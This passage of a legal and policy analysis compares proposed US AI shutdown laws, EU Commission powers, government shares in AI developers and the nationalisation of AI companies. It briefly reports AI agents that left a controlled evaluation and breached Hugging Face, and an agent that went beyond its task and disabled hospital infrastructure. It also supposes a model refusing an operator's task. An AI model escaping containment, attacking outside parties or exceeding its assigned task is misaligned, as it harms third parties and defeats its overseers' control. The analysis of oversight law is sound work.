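| Thune, Klobuchar and Cruz draft | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled; Commerce would supervise developers | Under negotiation; companies could challenge a ban on release | Not reported |

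The Kill Switch Act has the lowest threshold for harm but applies only after something has gone wrong. Its definition of loss of control requires only that the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, even if no deaths or damage result. The hospital case would probably qualify, because the agent acted outside its task and disabled critical infrastructure. The FRONTIER Act lets the government act before any harm occurs, but a single disabled server would fall far below its threshold. Its definition of catastrophic risk also excludes "lawful activity of the Federal Government", which could matter if an agency was running the agent.

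The Kill Switch Act lets a company ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order stays in force meanwhile. If the secretary has not answered after five days, the request fails. The company can also go to the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the order.

The FRONTIER Act has more steps. The secretary of commerce can issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgement, usually after giving the developer a chance to fix the problem. The developer has ten days to request a hearing, and the secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. A final order requires written findings, lasts 90 days and can be renewed only on new findings.

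Until there is a final order, a court can hear only constitutional objections. A suspension as short as the one Commerce imposed on Anthropic in June could therefore end before any judge was allowed to consider whether the evidence supported it.

The FRONTIER Act would bar officials, including the president, from using any other law to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If the government tried to use export controls for that purpose, the developer could ask a court to declare the action unenforceable. Officials could still use export controls for other reasons, such as keeping a model from China.

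Anthropic's draft gives a company the strongest protection, since an official would need a judge's approval to shut a model down. Federal judges can issue temporary orders within hours, and the facts of a real emergency might be clear enough for a quick ruling. A judge would find it harder to assess a model that had not yet done any harm, using test results that the developer's experts disputed.

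### Whether H.R. 9917 would have covered the Hugging Face breach

Lieu and Moran introduced their bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach. In the announcement, Office of Representative Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), they said the bill would address the problems the incident had caused, but the bill's text does not clearly support that claim.

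The first difficulty is that OpenAI had not released one of the models involved. A "covered entity" must make its technology available to others and must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. If a court applied those tests to each model separately, an unreleased model would never meet them, and a new model would not meet them until the year after it had earned enough. A court could more sensibly apply them to all of a company's large systems together. OpenAI would then almost certainly be covered, and the secretary could issue orders about any of its large systems, including unreleased ones, because the definition of covered technology does not require release.

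The testing exclusion is a bigger obstacle, because an incident counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking or provoking a system to find its faults. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the breach "occurred during an internal evaluation" designed to make models attempt advanced attacks. OpenAI could argue that the whole breach was structured testing.

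The government could answer that the test ended when the agents left the controlled environment. The bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", and Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in the test. Excluding red-teaming makes sense because companies should be free to provoke bad behaviour in a laboratory without triggering a shutdown, but that reason no longer applies when the system attacks an outside party.

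OpenAI's reading fits the bill's wording better, though, because the phrase "other structured testing" is undefined and does not mention a controlled environment. The drafters also included the exclusion twice, once for covered incidents in general and once for loss of control. Loss of control is the most plausible category for the breach, since nobody has shown that the breach caused $100 million in damage. As written, the bill probably would not have covered the breach, and an order based on it would have faced a serious challenge. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) identified the same problem in November.

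Congress could fix this by ending the exclusion once a system affects anyone who has not agreed to take part in the test. The FRONTIER Act already covers internal use, but the secretary would have had to find that OpenAI's agents posed an imminent risk of mass casualties or billion-dollar damage. The Hugging Face breach alone probably did not establish that.

### Objections and the sponsors' replies

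One objection to the Kill Switch Act is that the Trump administration would decide when to use the shutdown power, as Stan (2026) points out in *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models*. Lieu argues that officials already shut models down without proper rules. He says Washington had to "improvise with a blunt trade instrument" in June, with no defined thresholds or intermediate steps. His bill requires a proportionate response and a report to Congress.

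These safeguards would help, but the definition of loss of control gives officials wide discretion. It includes a system acting against its operator's instructions in a "high-stakes context". If the Pentagon were operating Claude and it refused a task because Anthropic had trained it to refuse such tasks, an official might call that loss of control. Anthropic could reply that the model was doing what its developer intended, but the bill does not settle what happens when the developer and the operator disagree.

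TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that businesses worry about losing a model they depend on. The bill would require the company to notify users where practicable. It would also require the secretary to consider the risk to critical infrastructure, and measures such as moving a service to a backup or an older model. It does not guarantee a replacement or compensation.

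Customers might also turn to foreign suppliers. The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026) warns that a "black-box" process for suspending American models could push users towards Chinese ones. It notes that a Chinese laboratory's share price roughly doubled after the June suspension, though share prices move for many reasons. This risk is more a reason to make the rules clear than to reject any shutdown power.

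The Kill Switch Act would not cover models whose weights anyone can download. The Office of Representative Lieu calls this a difficult problem, because the developer can no longer fix a model once people have copies. The omission is serious because these models are only months behind closed ones.

The main dispute over the FRONTIER Act concerns state law. The Act would prohibit states from imposing new duties on AI developers to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. The Office of Representative Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's audit law, SB 315, among the laws the Act targets. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, calling an earlier draft's federal preemption, or overriding, of state law a "non-starter".

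Scott Peters, a California Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, says uniform national standards are better than fifty different sets of rules. The sponsors also say that linking duties to spending on AI research spares smaller firms, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Representative Obernolte's office. Trahan has since moved towards the critics. On 19 November she published an outline that would keep state laws more protective than the federal rules, but the bill's text had not changed a week later.

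Critics of Anthropic's draft ask why a developer should help write the conditions for stopping its own product. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill* emphasises how high the threshold is. The draft would also let companies pay their own auditors, as long as the fee did not depend on the result, and would override many state rules. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had openly promoted these ideas since June and considered them "sensible policies". The judge's role is defensible after what happened to Anthropic this year. The high threshold is harder to defend, because the government could not use this power against a model that had repeatedly caused smaller disasters.

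Before the sponsors of the Senate draft had published it, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other advocacy groups tried to influence it by asking for binding safety standards set by the government, compulsory independent audits and freedom for states to go further. The negotiators were discussing part of this. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) describes a duty on developers to take reasonable care, with government auditors able to test their products, but also a ban on states enforcing certain laws of their own. Thune said such guardrails need not harm America's position in the AI race. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reports that the senators were also considering a role for federal courts, which Anthropic was also considering.

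### The European Commission's powers

The European Union already has a regulator that can take a frontier model off the market. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. It can demand documents, test a model itself and obtain access to the source code. If necessary, it can require the developer to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability or withdraw it from the European market. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold.

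The Commission can act without a judge's permission and without a minimum number of expected deaths. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with sales of $50 billion, the maximum is $1.5 billion, equal to 75 days of the highest penalty in the Kill Switch Act. The developer can challenge the decision in the EU's courts, but the challenge does not automatically suspend the decision. The European Parliament can dismiss the commissioners, but only all together and by a two-thirds vote.

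The Commission can remove a model from the European market but cannot stop an American owner from running it in California. The AI Act also generally excludes research and testing before a model's release. It does cover "testing in real world conditions", but that term describes planned trials, so an escape like the one at OpenAI fits it poorly. European and American drafters have both written rules mainly for products on sale, but some of the most dangerous behaviour may occur before release.

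### The bills after the November elections

By the end of November, neither House bill had passed. The Kill Switch Act was with the Homeland Security Committee, and the FRONTIER Act was with the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee. Unless Congress passes them by 3 January 2027, both will expire and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

Lieu wants his bill passed before then. Broadband Breakfast reports that House Democrats elected him chairman of their caucus on 18 November, which will give him a say in the new majority's agenda. He is also drafting a bill on testing, audits and disclosure that would let states set stricter rules. In September, people who spoke to Gold thought the Senate draft was the only proposal with a chance before 2027 and might appear within a week. By early December, no introduced version was public, and no member of Congress had publicly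 introduced Anthropic's draft.

Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a more sweeping Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, in September 2025. It would require developers to submit advanced models to the Energy Department for testing, with fines of at least $1 million a day for deploying a model in violation of the Act. The department would also have to develop proposals for controlling artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities, if it seemed likely to arise. Those proposals could include nationalisation, but the bill itself would not authorise the government to take over any company. It had not passed the Senate by early December. Bernie Sanders, who has a separate bill to transfer AI companies' shares to the public, has also proposed banning superintelligence permanently, according to AP.

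Winning control of Congress does not give Democrats the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto. Trump has said existing laws are enough, which Reuters took as a sign that he would not sign new rules for AI. A shutdown law would therefore need either his support or many Republican votes, and the strongest version would give the power to order a shutdown to officials he appoints.

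## Public shares and board seats

A government that owns shares in a developer can influence it from inside the company, without waiting for an emergency or a court. The Trump administration has already acquired stakes in 41 companies, according to a Cato Institute count cited in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. In 2026 OpenAI, President Trump and Senator Bernie Sanders all suggested that the government also take stakes in frontier developers, though with very different amounts of control.

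### Money without control, and control without money

An ordinary share entitles its holder to part of any dividend and usually to a vote, mainly for electing directors. Some companies also issue a special share that lets its holder veto certain decisions. These rights can come separately, so a government may have a lot of money at stake and no control, or a lot of control and little money at stake.

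The U.S. government owns a large stake in Intel but cannot choose any of the chip maker's directors. It acquired 9.9% of the company for $8.9 billion in August 2025, took no board seat and agreed to vote with the directors on most matters. According to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*, the stake was worth about $41 billion in late October 2026, down from a peak of $61 billion.

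When Japan's Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel in 2025, the U.S. government received a "golden share", which pays no dividend but lets Trump block plant closures and the transfer of jobs abroad. Later that year, U.S. Steel dropped a plan to stop processing steel at a plant in Illinois after the administration objected.

China's government buys small stakes in technology companies that come with rights a shareholder of that size could not normally expect. In 2020 a state-backed investor paid about 10.7 million yuan (some $1.6 million) for 1% of a subsidiary of Weibo, a social media company, and gained the right to appoint a director. The next year another state-backed investor bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and took one of its three board seats. Beijing can already order these companies to remove content and can withhold their licences, so a board seat is mainly useful because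 it lets an official hear about decisions before the company makes them.

### A 5% stake in OpenAI

On 5 June 2026 Trump told reporters that giving Americans pieces of the AI companies "almost becomes a partnership with the American public" (Axios, *Trump*, 2026). He spoke mostly about wealth and making AI more popular, and did not mention votes or directors.

The *Financial Times* reported on 2 July that OpenAI's Sam Altman had suggested giving the government 5% of the company. *OpenAI proposes 5% stake for US government amid Washington pressure* (Avcioglu, 2026) puts the value at about $42.6 billion, based on OpenAI's $852 billion valuation in March. That is about $125 for each American. If a public fund paid out 5% of the stake's value each year, each person would get about $6 a year. Altman wanted the other leading developers to give up the same percentage, but Anthropic was reportedly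 not in such talks, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI proposes handing over up to 5% stake to US government*.

A 5% holder could not stop a release or dismiss Altman, because the OpenAI Foundation appoints every director. The holder could still sue the directors for neglecting the company's public purpose, because OpenAI, like Anthropic, is a Delaware public benefit corporation. A shareholder with a proper reason can also ask to inspect some company records. Whether anyone used these rights would depend on who held the shares. TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put the shares in investment accounts for children, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund, which the state would own. A fund could use these rights much more easily than the holders of millions of children's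 accounts could.

Trump later told *TIME* "I might" when asked about government stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. By early December, neither company had announced a deal.

### Half of every large AI company

Sanders, an independent from Vermont, wants the public to have both the money and the votes that come with shares in AI companies. On 18 June he introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, S. 4825, in the U.S. Senate. It would apply to any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI models, data centres, AI chips or advanced robotics. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) lists Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia and SpaceX among these companies. Companies with other businesses would have 90 days to separate the AI part, and the government would take shares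 only in that part.

Each company would issue the government one new share for every existing share, so that the government held exactly half of every class of stock. Investors would keep their shares, but each share would represent half as much of the company. Whenever the company later issued shares to investors or staff, it would have to give the government an equal number for free. This would make raising money painful for developers that need enormous amounts of it. A company that handed over too few shares would have to hand over enough additional shares to give the government at least 60%.

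A new seven-member body, the Independent Commission for Democratic AI, would vote the government's shares. The president would appoint the commissioners for five-year terms from lists supplied by congressional leaders, and the Senate would confirm them. No more than four could belong to one party, and the president could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Supreme Court has been weakening such protections against dismissal since 2020. If it struck down the commission's, a president could threaten to dismiss commissioners over their votes at any large AI company.

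The commission would appoint directors to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. They could pursue these goals at shareholders' expense, and nobody could sue them for doing so.

In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, Bernie Sanders's Senate office estimates that paying out 5% of the fund a year would give every American more than $1,000. The arithmetic is right, since 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion. But under the bill, the payments must not require the fund to sell its shares, so most of the cash would have to come from dividends. In June, TAG24 described OpenAI and Anthropic as loss-making. To fund the payments, the commission would have to press companies for profits, which could conflict with its duty to promote safety.

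BillTrack50 (2026), a site that tracks legislation, lists one sponsor and no action after the bill went to the Finance Committee on the day Sanders introduced it. Like the shutdown bills, this one will almost certainly expire in January, and Trump could veto a new version.

### What happens to a founder's votes

Someone who owns half of a company's value can hold less than half of its votes. The table shows why at SpaceX, where each of Musk's Class B shares has ten times the votes of an ordinary Class A share. It uses his holdings from May 2026, before the company sold shares to the public, and assumes that a separated AI business would keep the same share structure.

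| What the government receives | Government's votes | Musk's votes |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of the company, in Class A shares | about 1% | about 84% |
| 50% of the company, in Class A shares | about 16% | about 71% |
| Half of each class, as in the Sanders bill | 50% | about 43% |

Sanders asked for half of each class of the company's shares. If he had asked only for half the total, Musk could have handed over ordinary shares and kept control. The requirement would reduce Zuckerberg's 61% of the votes at Meta to about 30%, and would do the same to the combined 61% held by Anthropic's founders.

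The bill would require Anthropic to issue a second Class T share, matching the one through which the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the directors. The trust and the commission would then hold one each, and if they disagreed over those directors, nobody could break the tie. Directors usually stay in office until someone replaces them, so a long disagreement would favour the current directors, although a Delaware court can appoint a custodian when shareholders are deadlocked.

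The bill requires the commission to elect as many directors as its shares allow, which could be all of them. In early descriptions of the plan, the government would get "equal board representation", in the words of PYMNTS's *Bernie Sanders Prepping Bill To Give the Public 50% Stakes*. In most American companies, the candidates with the most votes win. The commission would cast its full 50% every time, while some private shareholders never vote, so its candidates could easily beat everyone else's. Mergers and changes to the company's charter usually require more than half of all possible votes, so the commission could block them but would need at least one other shareholder's support to pass them.

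### Who would decide whether to release a model

If the commission elected the whole board, it could appoint a chief executive who shared its views on releases. With an evenly split board, the result would depend on what happens in a tie. Chief executives normally release products without a board vote, so the government's directors could object to a dangerous model but would lack the votes to stop it or to dismiss the chief executive. If the company's rules required the board to approve each frontier model, a tie would block the release. A law that gave the public half the seats without requiring such approval would therefore leave the founder's chosen executive in charge of releases.

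In the hospital case, a government director could have asked to see the company's tests of how far its agents strayed from their tasks. Directors have broad rights to company information, so this would have been better than reading a report the company had redacted. But the director would probably not have known about the agency's particular task, and could not have stopped an agent already running.

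Sanders also says that Americans "must have the ability to slow it down", which may conflict with his bill. The bill bars the commission from voting its shares in competing companies in a way that coordinates how they compete. If the commission made OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all delay their next models for six months, a court might well see that as coordination. If it slowed only one of them, the others would move ahead.

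American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition* raises the opposite worry, that directors with the same goals at every company would coordinate the companies anyway. To prevent such coordination, the Clayton Act, a competition law, generally bars one person from sitting on the boards of two competitors. A clause allowing joint delays on safety grounds, with published reasons, would make the bill clearer but would also give the commission more power over the industry.

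### The legal basis for the existing stakes

Trump bought the government's stake in Intel without a new law. The money was $5.7 billion in grants that Intel had won but not yet received under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law to support chip making, and $3.2 billion from a defence programme called Secure Enclave, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Floats US Government Stake in NVIDIA* (2026). The CHIPS Act does not clearly authorise the government to take shares, but Intel agreed to the deal, so it had little reason to challenge it.

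The Defense Department's stakes have a weaker legal basis. It bought 15% of MP Materials, a mining company, for $400 million and announced a $1 billion investment in L3Harris's missile-engine business. *Assessing the Legal Bases for the Defense Department's Equity Stakes* (Press, 2026) concludes that these investments are probably unlawful. The department has never publicly stated its legal authority for them, so the paper examines two likely sources.

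- **The Defense Production Act.** Section 303 lets the president "make provision" for purchases of industrial resources and for developing production. The department could argue that buying shares does this. But Congress originally used the phrase for contracts to buy raw materials, and put the power to acquire property in a separate part of the Act, which later lapsed. The president also has to certify a shortage and notify Congress, and Press found no sign that he had.
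- **The Industrial Base Fund.** Congress gave this defence fund billions of dollars for "investments" in 2025, which sounds like permission to buy shares. In December 2025, however, it listed the ways in which the department may spend the money, and share purchases are not on the list.

The administration's own conduct supports Press. It asked Congress for explicit power to take stakes, did not get it, and went ahead.

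A deal with OpenAI would be harder to justify than the one with Intel. According to Axios's *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026), it would probably need an Act of Congress. Even if OpenAI gave the government the shares for free, officials could not send the dividends to households without Congress's approval, because the Constitution lets only Congress decide how to spend federal money.

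Outsiders normally cannot challenge a deal that both sides want. Press identifies an exception when the government also buys from the company. If the Pentagon owned part of OpenAI and then gave it a contract, Google could protest that an official had chosen a supplier whose profits the department shared. No court has ruled on such a protest. The Senate's version of the 2027 defence bill would authorise some government stakes but limit their size and the industries involved.

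### A tax or a taking

OpenAI could give away shares voluntarily, but Sanders would force companies to issue them. The government owes nothing in return if this transfer is a tax, but the Fifth Amendment requires just compensation if it is a taking, in which the government acquires private property. The bill calls it an excise tax, while Reason's *Bernie Sanders proposes AI tax to give everyone $1,000 a month* (2026) calls it "seizing property".

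Some case law supports Sanders. In *Flint v. Stone Tracy* (1911), the Supreme Court upheld a federal excise tax on doing business as a corporation, measured by the company's income. The Court said in 2013 that taxes are not takings. Congress can set high rates, and the bill applies to every company above a threshold.

The other side can rely on *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015). A federal programme to support raisin prices had required growers to set aside part of their crop for the government, up to 47% in one year. The Court ruled that this was a taking, even though growers kept a claim to some of the proceeds. Under Sanders's proposal, shareholders would likewise keep something of value while the government took specific property, along with votes that raise no revenue. A company could not pay in cash instead.

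Even if the transfer is a tax, it faces a separate problem. The Constitution requires Congress to divide any "direct" tax, other than an income tax, among the states by population. This rule covers taxes on owning property but not taxes on business activity. Because Sanders measures his tax by ownership of the company and not by its sales or profits, a court could easily see it as a tax on property. Dividing such a tax by population would be unworkable for an industry concentrated in a few states.

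The bill would probably fail in its present form, mainly because it demands shares and control rather than the money a tax would normally demand. If a court ruled it a taking, the government would owe owners about $7 trillion, the value of the shares, which is more than it collects in a year. Congress could let companies pay in cash instead, but then those that could afford to would keep the government off their boards.

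A developer might also struggle to get a hearing in time. Federal law generally requires taxpayers to pay first and sue for a refund later, so the developer would have to issue the shares before it could sue. The government could then elect directors who dropped the case. The developer's private shareholders would probably need to bring their own lawsuit and persuade a judge not to apply the usual rule.

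### An investor that is also the regulator

Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute told CBS News that a government with stakes in companies is like a referee with "a personal stake in the teams". This is an immediate problem in AI. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI floats 5 percent government stake days after Washington delayed GPT-5.6* notes that in late June the government had just held up one of OpenAI's models. If the government had owned 5% of the company, the delay could have reduced the value of its shares. An official who later approved the model would have had trouble showing that money played no part.

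The government already takes 21% of AI companies' profits in corporation tax, which weakens the objection. But the tax applies to OpenAI's rivals too, whereas a stake in OpenAI alone gives the government a reason to favour OpenAI over Anthropic. Altman's suggestion of equal stakes in all the leading developers would reduce the favouritism, but officials would still have an interest in the whole industry's growth, and smaller companies outside the scheme could suffer.

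The government's conflict of interest grows with its stake. If a safety order cut share prices by 10%, the government would lose about $4 billion on a 5% stake in OpenAI, but $700 billion on the Sanders fund. Because millions of households would expect annual payments from the fund, the larger loss would give the government a serious political reason not to issue the order.

Sanders replies that a few billionaires now decide the future of AI "with no democratic input". His argument is strong in the case of SpaceX, where only Musk's votes can remove Musk. If the commission held half of every class of shares, it would need only a few more votes from other shareholders to remove him. A 5% stake in OpenAI would give the public almost no such power, but it would still give the government a reason to protect the company's share price.

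The public would have an indirect voice. Voters could not dismiss the commissioners, who would serve fixed terms and appoint directors most people had never heard of. The commission would publish its votes every quarter, but its annual report on what its directors did could omit confidential company information, which would often include decisions to release a model.

Congress could reduce the conflict by creating golden shares like the one in U.S. Steel. A public body would hold one share in each frontier developer, with no dividend and a right to block a release on safety grounds. Officials would then have no profit to protect, and a founder's extra votes could not override the veto. Trump personally holds the U.S. Steel vetoes while he is president, which would be a poor model for AI. To avoid replacing one unaccountable decision-maker with another, Congress would have to decide who could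 use the veto, require written reasons and let the company appeal to a court.

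## Full nationalisation: authority, price and what can be taken

A golden share would leave the developer in private hands. Some people, including the American journalist Ackerman in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), want the state to take the whole company. A government that tried this would need legal authority to seize the company, money to compensate its owners and a way to keep the models running. American courts have ruled on authority and payment in disputes over steel mills, coal mines, a laundry and a president's tapes, but none of these cases involved property that the state could copy in an afternoon, as it could an AI model.

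### Whether the president can act alone

On 8 April 1952, hours before steelworkers were due to strike, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills. The United States was at war in Korea, and Truman feared a strike would disrupt the supply of weapons. The secretary told the companies' own presidents to carry on as managers for the government, so almost nothing changed in the mills. The companies went to court at once. On 2 June the Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer*, that Truman had no power to seize the mills. He returned them, and the workers went on strike.

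Lawyers now rely mostly on a separate opinion by Justice Robert Jackson, who thought a president's power depends on what Congress has done about the subject.

The president's power to seize private property is strongest when Congress has authorised the seizure. President Woodrow Wilson took over the railways in December 1917 under an army spending law that let him seize transport systems in wartime. The following March, Congress set the owners' payment at their average operating income over three earlier years. It also required the government to return the railways after the war, which it did in 1920. If Congress passed a similar law for an AI developer, the owners would have little chance of stopping the takeover. The Supreme Court gives Congress wide latitude to decide what counts as a public use of property, so the dispute would mostly be over how much the owners were paid.

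When Congress has said nothing, the president acts in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight", where presidential authority depends on events. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the Court let the president suspend Americans' legal claims against Iran as part of the deal that freed the hostages in Tehran, because Congress had accepted such settlements for many years. Congress has never accepted anything like the seizure of a software company.

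The president is weakest when he acts against the will of Congress. Jackson put the steel seizure here, because Congress had passed several laws on seizing industrial property and Truman had not followed any of them. A president who seized Anthropic today would probably have the same problem:

- The Defense Production Act's power to requisition property lapsed in 1953.
- The Selective Service Act lets the president take over a "plant, mine, or other facility" whose owner refuses a compulsory defence order, but the computers that run Claude mostly sit in other companies' buildings.
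- The emergency law behind most American sanctions allows confiscation only of foreign property, and only during hostilities or after an attack.

If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act in its current form, its limits on the use of other laws would weaken the president's position further.

A court victory might not help an AI company as much as it helped the steelmakers. The first judge they asked refused to stop the seizure, a second ordered it stopped three weeks later, and the Supreme Court ruled 55 days after the seizure began. The owners then got back the same mills. If the government held a developer's servers for 55 days, the company could recover its offices and accounts, but no judge could be sure that officials had deleted every copy of the weights. The company would therefore have to persuade a judge on the first night of the seizure to forbid copying.

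### Taking something the owner still has

The Fifth Amendment requires compensation only for private property. Shares, offices and cash clearly qualify. Model weights, which are probably what a government would want first, are less certain to qualify. Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, explains that copyright does not cover weights because a mathematical process produces them without a human author, and that patents suit few of the improvements developers make. This leaves trade secrecy, which protects information only while the owner keeps it secret.

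The main precedent is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). To get its pesticides approved, Monsanto had to give the Environmental Protection Agency its test data, and for some years the law guaranteed that such data would stay secret. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets are private property, and that the agency owed Monsanto compensation if it used data submitted in those years to approve competitors' products.

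Developers have started to use this argument. In December 2025 xAI sued California over a law that requires companies to describe their training data, calling the law an uncompensated taking. A federal judge refused to block it the following March because xAI had not shown that such general descriptions threatened any secret, and xAI appealed. A developer ordered to hand over its weights could easily show that the order threatened its secrets.

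The company would have more trouble showing what it had lost, because it could still run its model and sell access to it after the government copied the weights. Richard Nixon faced a similar problem when he sued for compensation after the Supreme Court had allowed the government to keep his papers. The government argued that he could still consult them, but in 1992 the D.C. Circuit ruled that this did not matter, because he had lost the right to keep other people out. A trade secret consists of little more than that right, so a developer would have a strong claim that copying its weights is a taking.

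The company's loss depends on what officials do with their copy. If the Pentagon runs the model only for its own staff, the company loses one customer. If officials give the weights to a rival, the company is in Monsanto's position. If they publish the weights, the company loses the secret permanently. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that would have made tobacco companies disclose their ingredients, but the two judges in the majority disagreed about the reason. Musser reports that one judge thought disclosure destroyed the property completely, which always requires payment. The other weighed the economic loss, the companies' reasonable expectations when they invested and the character of the government's action. Under the second approach, a developer that had accepted a government licence with no promise of secrecy might receive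 much less compensation.

A government that wanted to be the only holder of a model would also have to stop the company from using it. Congress did something similar with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which transferred all material usable in a nuclear bomb to the government, with compensation. The Act also stopped anyone from patenting a nuclear weapon and restricted information about how to make one. This worked fairly well because the material is rare and hard to make, and the government already held nearly all of it, having paid for the bomb project. A model's weights, however, fit on a few disks, so an employee who kept a copy would be very difficult to catch.

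The state may owe nothing if it destroys property in an emergency. In *United States v. Caltex* (1952), the Supreme Court refused compensation to oil companies after the American army blew up their depots in Manila as Japanese troops approached. A president who deleted a model while it was attacking the electricity grid could make a decent case for paying nothing, but that case would fail if the Pentagon had kept a copy to use.

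Under *Monsanto*, an owner also generally cannot stop a taking in advance if Congress has authorised it and provided a way to get paid. The owner has to sue for money instead. The Court approved a scheme that required companies to go to arbitration before they could go to court. Congress could therefore take the weights of every frontier model years before arbitrators settled their value.

### The price a court would set

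The normal measure of compensation is fair market value, the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller on the day of the taking. Courts base it on the owner's loss, even if the state has gained far more.

They also exclude any value that the government's own need has created. During the Second World War, the government requisitioned so many tugboats that their price rose. In *United States v. Cors* (1949), the Supreme Court held that the government did not have to pay the owner of one of them for this increase. If one company had a dominant AI system, the rule would stop it from charging a desperate government whatever it liked. The rule would take little off Anthropic's price today because, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*, government contracts bring in less than 1% of the company's revenue.

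The same principle can protect owners. If rumours of nationalisation halved a company's share price, the shareholders could ask a court to ignore the fall. Their case would be harder to make if the price had fallen because Congress had earlier regulated the company for some other reason. In 1953 the government paid the physicist Enrico Fermi and his colleagues $300,000 for a patent on a process essential to making plutonium. By then, the Atomic Energy Act had left them almost no other lawful customer. If Congress banned the sale of a model and bought its developer a month later, the owners would argue that the ban was part of the purchase, and a court might well agree. That argument would be much weaker if the purchase instead followed five years of evenly enforced safety rules.

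#### Taking a company for a few months

A government might take control of a developer only for the length of an emergency. In 1943 the US government took over coal mines to prevent a strike and held the Pewee Coal Company's mine for more than five months. *United States v. Pewee Coal* (1951) established that this was a taking, although the company's managers had stayed in their jobs. Four justices thought the government should bear the losses of a business it had seized and run, as any other operator would. A fifth thought it should pay only for losses caused by its own orders, which came to $2,241.46 in Pewee's case. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to finanzen.at's *Where Will Anthropic Stock Be in 5 Years?* (2026), so a government that seized it could have to pay far more under the first view than the second.

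Rent alone may not be enough either. In 1942 the army took over the Kimball Laundry in Omaha and used it for more than three years to wash soldiers' clothes. Kimball had no other plant, so it lost its customers. The Supreme Court ruled in 1949 that the army had to pay for any lasting damage to the value of Kimball's trade as well as for the use of the building.

An AI developer would have a much larger claim of this kind. Kimball got back laundry machines that still worked. Downloadable models are about half a year behind the leading ones, so a company that lost control of its research for six months could get back a model with no lead over them. Compensation for a temporary seizure might then approach compensation for a permanent one.

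#### Things without a market

Shares in Anthropic have a price every working day, but nobody has publicly sold the weights of a leading closed model. Courts and arbitrators have valued unique property before, with erratic results.

Abraham Zapruder filmed the assassination of President Kennedy in 1963. A government board later declared the film an official record, and the government took it in 1998. A year later, arbitrators awarded his family $16 million for the 26 seconds of film, by two votes to one. The family kept the copyright, so the government was paying for the original strip of film, which was valuable because there was only one. The original of an AI model's weights is worth no more than a copy, so a developer would instead be asking for the value of keeping others from having a copy.

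The Fifth Amendment lets the government pay after it takes property, but the government owes interest for the delay. Congress took Nixon's papers in 1974, and his estate, which had asked for more than $200 million, settled for $18 million 26 years later. At 4.5% interest, each year of delay in paying for a $2 trillion company would add about $90 billion.

European governments may be able to pay less. In *Lithgow v. United Kingdom* (1986), a case about British shipbuilders and aircraft makers, the European Court of Human Rights held that a state nationalising an industry does not always owe the full market value. When Britain nationalised the bank Northern Rock in 2008, it told the valuer to assume that the bank had no state support, and he valued the shares at nothing.

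### What Anthropic or OpenAI would cost

OpenAI hoped this autumn that investors would value it at $1.4 trillion. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Reportedly Raises $15B At $1.25 Trillion Valuation* reports that the company had to accept $1.25 trillion and got half the money it wanted.

In October, investors discussed valuing Anthropic at up to $2 trillion. Its shares closed at $121.04 on 3 December, valuing the company at $1.62 trillion, according to finanzen.at's *Anthropic Stock Is Up 45.8% in a Week* (2026). That figure appears to count only existing shares, but a state taking the whole company would also have to buy out employees' options and other rights to future shares. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* puts the company's value on the first day of trading, when the shares closed at about $97, at $1.3 trillion without those rights and $1.8 trillion with them. At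 the same ratio, the full price on 3 December would be about $2.2 trillion.

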